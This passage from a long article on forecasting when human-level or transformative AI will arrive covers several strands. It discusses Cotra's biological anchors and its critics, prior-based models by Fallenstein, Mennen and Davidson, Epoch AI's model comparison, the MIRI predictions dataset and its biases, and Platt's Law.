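Yudkowsky objected to estimating a compute requirement at all. In his 2021 essay he argued that the first successful method would probably use compute differently from the methods of 2020, and that Cotra's parameters might not even describe it if, for instance, an important component was not a neural network. An estimate of the compute needed to train a brain-sized network would then be of little use for predicting the date.

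In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, answered that Cotra had allowed for this. He read her estimate as a "soft upper bound", meaning that by the time a project can afford the expensive route she described, someone will have taken either that route or a cheaper one. On this view, new methods can bring the date forward, but they don't make the expensive route harder.

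This reply works only if the compute-intensive route leads to transformative AI. Yudkowsky doubted that it did, and suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to human size would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something close to the existing design was a strong contender, especially with decades of further innovation. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting under Yudkowsky's essay, argued that the amount of computation biology used is a reasonable upper bound if people can find any algorithm that evolution could find. She thought the neural network anchors need a further assumption, because nothing in biology guarantees that a brain-sized network trained with modern methods will perform like a brain. Cotra placed 65% of her weight on the neural network anchors.

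Calling 2052 a soft upper bound also conflicts somewhat with treating it as a median, because the chance of transformative AI by a soft upper bound should be well over half. Cotra agreed that her probabilities were too low in the long run, since they left out other possible routes, but she expected them to be too high in the short run, when data, testing or regulation might hold a project back. She treated the result as a rough central estimate. Karnofsky's own median was 2060, later than the supposed bound, because he thought such an unusual claim carried a burden of proof. That is a defensible way to form an opinion, but it means his date reflects a good deal of caution as well as the model.

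### How the forecast looked in 2026

By early 2026, most forecasts of human-level AI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Alexander thought a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. He still thought Cotra had been right about most of what her contemporaries disputed. Progress since 2020 had come largely from more compute, algorithmic improvements had acted like a multiplier on that compute, and Cotra's estimates of spending and hardware prices had been close.

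The large error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Alexander took his figures from a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who had used Epoch AI's data to check Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the measured rate was about 200%, or a threefold improvement.

Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a leading system of 2012, halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She then assumed a slower rate, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but could not yet aim directly at transformative AI. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for a little under a third of her error. The rest came from the evidence she used, because later research found much faster gains on hard tasks than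 on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become easy. Cotra had written that she had done "very little research" on this part of the model, and the pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist had cited this as a reason for distrust.

Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The 3.6-fold figure fits Davidson better than Cotra. At that rate, the trillionfold gap would take about 22 years to cover, near the median of 2043 in Davidson's update, whereas Cotra's trends after 2025 multiply to about 2.4-fold a year. At 10.7-fold a year, the gap would close in under 12 years. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the result was 2030.

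Alexander found this encouraging for forecasters, since correcting one or two inputs would have produced a forecast that looked prescient six years later. But 2030 matched what people in the field expected in early 2026, which is weaker support than a match with the event itself. Crox also knew which input to correct. The original model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as 2030, and Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had explained that it was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress.

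The odd anchors affected the forecast less than critics had feared. Removing every anchor except the one for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out. Alexander could not tell whether this was good design or luck.

The record up to then was mixed on Yudkowsky's objection. Scaling had not stopped near GPT-3, and no new approach had replaced neural networks. The main surprise was test-time compute, introduced around 2024, which lets a model do more computation while answering. Alexander thought this too small a change to count as the shift Yudkowsky had in mind, but it is at least a partial example because it improved results through a use of compute that Cotra's model did not track. Yudkowsky had also argued that either deep learning would pay off early or researchers would find something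 better before the 2050s, and his preference for earlier dates has held up better than his reasons for doubting the method.

### Forecasting from the time already spent

Two analyses on the list start from the fact that researchers have worked on human-level AI for decades without success, and avoid the question of what it requires.

Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen, in 2013, modelled the wait for a clear sign that human-level AI was imminent. AI Impacts reports that they used a Pareto distribution, a curve in which long waits are unlikely but not extremely so, and took the field to be about 60 years old. If T is the total wait, m the shortest possible wait and a the exponent, which sets how fast the curve falls, then for any t of at least m:

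P(T > t) = (m/t)^a

In 2013 the wait had already lasted 60 years. To find the chance that it lasts beyond t, given that it has passed 60, divide (m/t)^a by (m/60)^a. The unknown m cancels out:

P(T > t, given T > 60) = (60/t)^a

With an exponent of 1, this is 60/t, which equals one half when t is 120. The median is therefore 60 years away, in about 2073. An exponent of 1 is the natural choice for someone who thinks the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the wait, which implies an even chance that the wait is less than half over.

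The formula gives a very wide range around the median, with a 10% chance of a sign within seven years and a 10% chance of waiting more than 540. The average wait is infinite. An exponent of 2 would cut the median to another 25 years, and an exponent of one half would raise it to 180. With an exponent of 1, each further year without a sign moves the median date two years later, whatever happened in AI during that year. The formula is a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing else, but it ignores the growth in researchers and computing power.

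Davidson's 2021 report, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, kept the basic idea and added some information. He treated AI research as a series of trials, all failures so far, and generalised a formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Let p be the chance of success on the first trial. In a simple version of the generalised rule, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is:

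1 / (n + 1/p)

Laplace's original rule sets p at one half, giving 1/(n + 2). Applied to years of AI research since the field began in 1956, it would have implied a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 98% chance by 2020. Davidson therefore looked for a more reasonable first-trial probability, using evidence such as how long comparable problems had taken.

If p is 1/300 and each calendar year is one trial, the chance of success in 2021 after 64 failures is 1/364, or about 0.3%. The chance of failing every year from 2021 through 2100 is the product of 80 fractions, 363/364 × 364/365 × ... × 442/443, which simplifies to 363/443, or 82%. The chance of success by 2100 is therefore about 18%, close to Davidson's 20%.

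His figure combines many such calculations. As Epoch AI explained in a 2023 review of AI forecasts, he also varied the starting date and the definition of a trial, which could be a year of one researcher's work instead of a calendar year. He weighted each version and lowered the weight of those that had made early success likely. His combined chance is 6% by 2030 and 11% by 2050, compared with 3% and 8% in the example. The combined figures are probably higher because research effort and computing power were growing quickly, so versions that count them fit more trials into the next few decades.

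In the simple case, the result depends most on the first-trial probability, p. A p of 1/100 gives a 33% chance by 2100, and a p of 1/1,000 gives 7%. With Laplace's p of one half, Davidson's formula gives a median wait of another 65 years after 64 failures, almost the same doubling as in Fallenstein and Mennen's approach. Setting p at 1/300 in effect adds about 300 years of imaginary failures to the record and raises the median wait to 363 years.

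### How much the method changes the answer

Epoch AI's review compares five models of when transformative or human-level AI will arrive. Epoch staff weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate.

| Model | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 | Median date | Staff weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
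| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 11% | 20% | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Economic phase transitions | 8% | 21% | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Count of research insights | 8% | 15% | After 3000 | 0.03 |

The first two models project the inputs that a known route to human-level AI needs, such as compute or brain-scanning technology. The other three rely on broader historical patterns and give a large chance that human-level AI is centuries away. Epoch AI interpreted those late dates as representing futures in which AI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs. The weighted average of all five models has a median of 2089.

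The review treats personal and group judgments separately. Their medians were between 2039 and 2060, and a weighted combination gave 2045. Most of these forecasters seem to have given more weight to recent progress in AI than to the long record of failure. Samotsvety, a team of experienced forecasters whose judgment Epoch AI's staff weighted most heavily, had moved its forecast earlier, partly by relying less on the historical models.

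Epoch AI's review included only forecasts that were easy to express as probabilities and preferred those with detailed explanations, so it left out Kokotajlo's. In this respect its rule for inclusion is stricter than the list's. Muehlhauser's essay, which is on the list but gives no date, could not have qualified either. The rule is looser in that it allowed a survey and the forecasting site Metaculus, where participants need not give reasons. Only two of the review's five models, Cotra's and Davidson's, are on the list.

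Readers of the list have to decide how to combine Cotra's median of 2050 with Davidson's 20% chance by 2100. Epoch AI's staff disagreed about how to weight the forecasts. One staff member gave 50% of the weight to Davidson's model and 42% to Cotra's, which implies about a 46% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Another gave 8% to Davidson's and 83% to Cotra's, which implies about a 68% chance from the same five forecasts.

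## What past predictions show, and how they have been used in disputes

The analyses on the list tended to put human-level AI about 25 years away, whatever their method. This figure is based on the ten entries that give a single year, a median or an expected date, and leaves out ranges and bounds. The ten dates were 10, 19, 24, 25, 25, 27, 30, 42, 49 and 60 years ahead, with a median of 26 years and a mean of 31.

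The median changes little under other reasonable rules. Including Good's forecast, using the midpoint of its range, lowers it to 25. The list counts Kurzweil's 2029 prediction from his 2005 book, but Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, traces it back to 1999. Counting from 1999 raises the median to 28.5.

Ten forecasts are too few to prove much. Even if they were independent draws from a large population of forecasts, a 98% confidence interval for that population's median would run from 19 to 49 years. They are also far from independent, since eight of the ten rest at least partly on hardware trends. Fallenstein and Mennen's 60 years is just the age they assumed for the field.

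The five oldest forecasts, from 1978 to 2005, placed human-level AI a median of 25 years away, and the five newest, from 2009 to 2020, placed it a median of 27 years away. The newer forecasts were made 22 years later on average, so they should have been about 22 years shorter if both groups had predicted the same date.

### Dates that have passed and dates about to fall due

Four of the forecasts had failed by December 2026 under any sensible definition of human-level AI. Moravec's date was 1988, Good's range ended in 2003, Voss's limit was 2017, and Yudkowsky's date was 2021. Moravec had, however, made his date conditional on software keeping up. It is too early to call Vinge's forecast wrong. AI Impacts' summary gives his limit as 2023, but his own outer limit was 2030.

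The next predicted dates are Legg's 2028 and Kurzweil's 2029. Legg's is an expected date, so it would not be refuted just because human-level AI had not arrived by the end of 2028. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two to three years, which is close to Legg's date. By AGI Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and he has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. Kurzweil still held to his date in September 2026, according to ma.hu's Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

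*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) quotes Kurzweil's prediction that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029". To pass, a machine has to be taken for a person in conversation. Other forecasters set quite different conditions for their predictions to count as right. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compared three of them in November 2026, and the table adds Hassabis and Kurzweil.

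| Forecaster | Event | Date | Years ahead in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report 2026* | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 | 1 |
| Kokotajlo | AI that does an AI laboratory's coding in place of people | 2028 | 2 |
| Hassabis | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | 2028–2029 | 2–3 |
| Kurzweil | AI that passes the Turing test | 2029 | 3 |
| LEAP panel | AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | 2050 (median) | 24 |

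LEAP is a panel of experts and experienced forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The *State of AI Report* is an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, who grades his own predictions a year later. He scored two of the previous year's ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. He counts a prediction as right only if every condition in it comes true. Lee points out that nobody can apply that rule to "AGI 2027", because it has no conditions.

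Different people made these forecasts, so definitions cannot explain the whole gap between 2027 and 2050. But definitions still affect whether people judge a forecast correct. Looking at the same machines in 2029, one person could say Kurzweil was right because they converse like people, and another could say he was wrong because they cannot yet do 90% of desk work at an expert's standard. Kokotajlo's two dates also don't show how much he has changed his mind, because the list has him expecting transformative AI before 2040, while his 2028 forecast is for a narrower achievement.

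The LEAP median is the same year as Cotra's entry on the list. It is 24 years ahead, close to typical for the list. The other four forecasts give far shorter timelines than any entry on the list except Voss's.

### The MIRI dataset

The MIRI dataset is a larger and rougher source. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for MIRI and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how the group cut these to 65. The group removed survey results, duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, predictions collected in a biased way, and some that were not about general AI, and added a few that Wang and Potter had missed.

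Most people who talk about the future of AI do not state a median arrival date, so AI Impacts recorded up to two years for each statement: the earliest year by which it implies that AI is more likely than not, and the latest year at which it implies that AI is less likely than not. For example, "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second year, 2080. The median is 2037 for the "more likely than not" years and 2033 for the "less likely than not" years.

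These years can be misleading because a claim that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as 3000, even if the speaker privately expects it in 2040. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the original dataset with Kaj Sotala, had instead used the midpoint of any range. Under that rule, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be recorded 50 years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

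As in the list, the predictions in the dataset show little trend over time. The correlation between the year a prediction was made and the number of years until the predicted date is 0.13, so the date of writing accounts for less than 2% of the variation. Predictions from before and after 2000 have similar distributions. This is weaker evidence against a long-run trend than it looks, because most of the 65 predictions date from a single twenty-year period, which is too short to reveal one.

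Six predictions from before 1980 stand out because all of them fell below the dataset's median distance of 30 years. If each had an even chance of doing so, the probability of all six would be 1.6%. But a 1972 survey suggests that these six people were not typical of their time. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that the median answer among the survey's 63 respondents was fifty years, longer than in most modern surveys. That median is crude because the questionnaire seems to have offered no choice between twenty and fifty years, but 63 people are still better evidence about the early field than six.

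The predicted date depends more on who makes the prediction than on when they make it. Among predictions since 2000, the median for researchers who work specifically on AGI was 2033, 18 years earlier than the median for other AI researchers, though the groups had only 13 and 16 people respectively. Surveys also tend to give later dates than public statements by similar people. AI Impacts puts the difference at about a decade, which is generous given that only three of seven surveys gave later dates, by 7, 11 and 23 years. One gave a date 2 years earlier, and three fell within the range of the comparable statements. But people may publicly name a later year than their true median, so the real gap could be wider.

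AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) attributes these differences to two biases. Optimists are more likely to become experts in a field, which might make the median about two decades too early. People are also more likely to publish short forecasts than long ones, which might account for a little less than a decade. Both biases should affect the list, since it consists of published analyses by people who chose to write about AI. Both estimates of bias are guesses, though, and AGI researchers may expect AI sooner because they know more about it.

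AI Impacts found almost no support for another suspected bias, the "Maes-Garreau law", by which people predict that a technology will arrive just in time to save their own lives. The correlation between predictors' ages and how far ahead they placed AI was −0.017. Armstrong and Sotala had reached the same conclusion after finding that only 12 of the 55 predictors whose lifespans they could estimate put AI within five years of their own expected death.

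### The claim that experts do no better than laypeople

The best-known finding from this data was a mistake. Armstrong and Sotala reported in 2012 that 62 expert predictions looked almost the same as 33 non-expert ones, with about a third of each group putting AI 16 to 25 years away. They concluded that there was no evidence that experts added any value.

Armstrong and Sotala's public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. AI Impacts concluded that they had instead used a column for how each person arrived at a date, where one possible answer was "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had that label and 33 did not. Sotala agreed that they had probably used this column. The label covered experts who trusted their intuition and non-experts who relied on experts, so an expert who built a model counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups, and the AI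 researcher Marcus Hutter was classed as a non-expert.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by profession:

| Group | Predicting AI in 10–25 years | Predicting AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ, as far as such sparse data can show, but that doesn't mean the experts are more accurate. Armstrong and Sotala's other reasons for doubt didn't depend on the faulty column. Experts predict well when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, and nobody forecasting human-level AI gets such feedback. Experts' predictions were also often fifty years apart, so many of them had to be badly wrong.

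Shorter forecasts can already be checked against what happened. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. AI experts expected slower progress than occurred, but they were more accurate than the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months took six to eighteen. This weakens the case for correcting forecasts by discounting the optimists, because the people with the most reason for optimism were nearly right over this period. But 18 months of progress is much easier to predict than a date decades away.

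### Why failed predictions look different from all predictions

Armstrong and Sotala also compared the whole collection with the 15 predictions that had already failed. They found the two similar and inferred that recent predictions probably had the same faults as the old ones. AI Impacts objected that this comparison is misleading because predictions with short timelines fail first.

Suppose, for example, that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predicted when AI would arrive. One said in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. At the end of 2010 there is still no AI. All three predictions from 1980 have failed, along with two from 1990 and one from 2000.

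| Years ahead | Predictions made 1980–2000 | Failed by the end of 2010 | New predictions needed in 2010 for a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 20 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 30 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

If three new people in 2010 follow the old habit, the whole collection will have four predictions of each length, while the failed 10-, 20- and 30-year predictions are in the ratio 3:2:1. The failures differ from the whole even though nobody has changed their behaviour. They would match only if the newcomers predicted differently. The smallest group that works has nine people, six of whom predict AI in 10 years, three in 20 and none in 30. This brings the totals to 9, 6 and 3, which is also 3:2:1.

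If failed predictions resemble predictions as a whole, that therefore suggests forecasting habits have changed, the reverse of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred. The effect would disappear if the predicted times to AI were short compared with the gaps between predictions, but in the MIRI dataset both are around twenty years.

AI Impacts' direct comparison of predictions from before and after 2000 is a better test, and forecasting habits in the two periods do look similar. That counts somewhat against recent forecasts, since people who were learning from events should presumably have changed their answers. But a forecaster can have good reasons to keep predicting AI the same number of years away. Someone who gives AI a 2.6% chance of arriving in any year, given that it has not arrived yet, will always have a median 26 years away. That forecast is consistent, but it implies that the forecaster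 learned nothing about the date from forty years of research.

### Open Philanthropy's studies

Luke Muehlhauser, whose 2013 essay is on the list, studied this material for Open Philanthropy's investigation of the risks from advanced AI. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser, 2015) cites the list by name in a table of sources, and is the only direct outside citation of it that is easy to find. AI Impacts (2016) keeps a record of citations of its work, which it admits is incomplete. The record has five items under AI timelines, two of them Muehlhauser's, but links none of them to the list by name. It also has 23 items for the group's 2016 survey.

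Muehlhauser first defined human-level AI, which few forecasters had done. His definition was a machine that could do 95% of occupations as well as the median worker, with at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. The LEAP panel's limit is five times the worker's cost. If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, as hardware forecasts assume, that difference alone would put the two milestones about sixteen years apart.

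Muehlhauser saw the median forecast move about one year later per calendar year on a chart that combined the MIRI dataset, the surveys and some of the analyses Grace had collected. He suspected that people with no real idea choose something between 10 and 50 years, because a shorter forecast seems unreasonable and a longer one seems overconfident. He was also unimpressed that hardware extrapolations agreed with expert opinion, since the experts had probably read Moravec and Kurzweil. He answered the question in his title with "Very little", and his 70% confidence interval ran from 10 to 120 years. But he confidently and correctly predicted that human-level AI would not arrive within ten years.

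In a second study, from 2016, Muehlhauser checked the original sources to see how over-optimistic early researchers had been. Some were very optimistic. Good guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had changed his guess to the early 1990s, so his date moved nearly two years later for every year that passed. But some of the famous examples are unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him Ronald. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but he also expected people to keep an advantage in several kinds of job.

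Muehlhauser found only three individual predictions published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by Waltz. This leaves little evidence that AI researchers have been promising human-level machines continuously since the 1950s.

He also found that the 65 predictions came from a narrow group. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and 23 from Kruel's interviews, which leaves 19 others (his page gives 29, which would bring the total to 75). He concluded that nobody should read much into patterns in this data. The warning also applies to AI Impacts' list, which has fewer entries and some of the same authors.

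### Platt's Law

In 2021 people read a pattern into the data. Yudkowsky, criticizing Cotra's method, cited Platt's Law, the half-joking rule that any forecast puts strong AI thirty years after the day it is made. Cotra's 2020 forecast of 2050 fitted the rule exactly. He suggested that her model had enough adjustable numbers to produce whatever answer sounded reasonable.

In 1993, Vinge reported Charles Platt's observation that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's "for thirty years". Platt's original remark described how long people had been making such claims, not how far ahead each one looked. Vinge gave calendar dates so that nobody could accuse him of a forecast that moved along with the present.

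Matthew Barnett, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, drew the thirty-year line of Platt's law on AI Impacts' graph of the MIRI dataset and thought the law held up well for something said half in jest. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky disagreed. He expected that a trend line fitted to the points would not be close to Platt's and would predict a date later than 2050 for Cotra. Both men were arguing about the MIRI dataset and did not use the list, although Cotra, Moravec and Vinge are all on it.

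Barnett was roughly right about the median prediction, which was 30 years ahead. Another commenter put the median at about 35 years for predictions since 1994, which slightly supports Karnofsky. The law describes individual forecasts poorly. In Armstrong's tally, 58% of predictions were either 10 to 25 years ahead or more than 75, so most differed from 30 years by at least five.

Scott Alexander checked three famous predictions in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). By his count, Moravec in 1988 and Kurzweil in 2001 each gave a date 22 years away, and Vinge gave one exactly 30 years away. These results depend on which text one chooses. Alexander used 2023 as Kurzweil's date, while the list has 2029, and Vinge's actual range was 12 to 37 years.

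Whether Cotra's model could have produced almost any date matters more than whether her date matched a joke. Alexander changed several of her assumptions at once, including the weights on the anchors and the limit on spending, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Crox's later corrections to Davidson's version brought its date to 2030. Reasonable people using this kind of model in 2020 could therefore have got anything from 10 to 45 years. A range that wide makes the bias Yudkowsky suspected possible, but it is not evidence that Cotra was biased.

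Karnofsky's other answer was that "a few decades" had been a good forecast for several decades. He took Moravec's 1988 forecast to be 2010 to 2020. If transformative AI came around 2060, as Karnofsky expected, that forecast would still look impressive compared with the common view that AI was nowhere near and could be ignored. This defence is stronger the earlier AI arrives.

Under Platt's Law, a forecast made in 2026 would give a date of 2056. That is later than the whole range Alexander gave for most forecasts in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and six years later than even the LEAP panel's median. Forecasts no longer fit the pattern, but the complaint about it continues. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) compared superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years away, and republished his sceptical 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. Kurzweil has not changed his date,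 which was 24 years away when Quiggin wrote the review and is now three years away.
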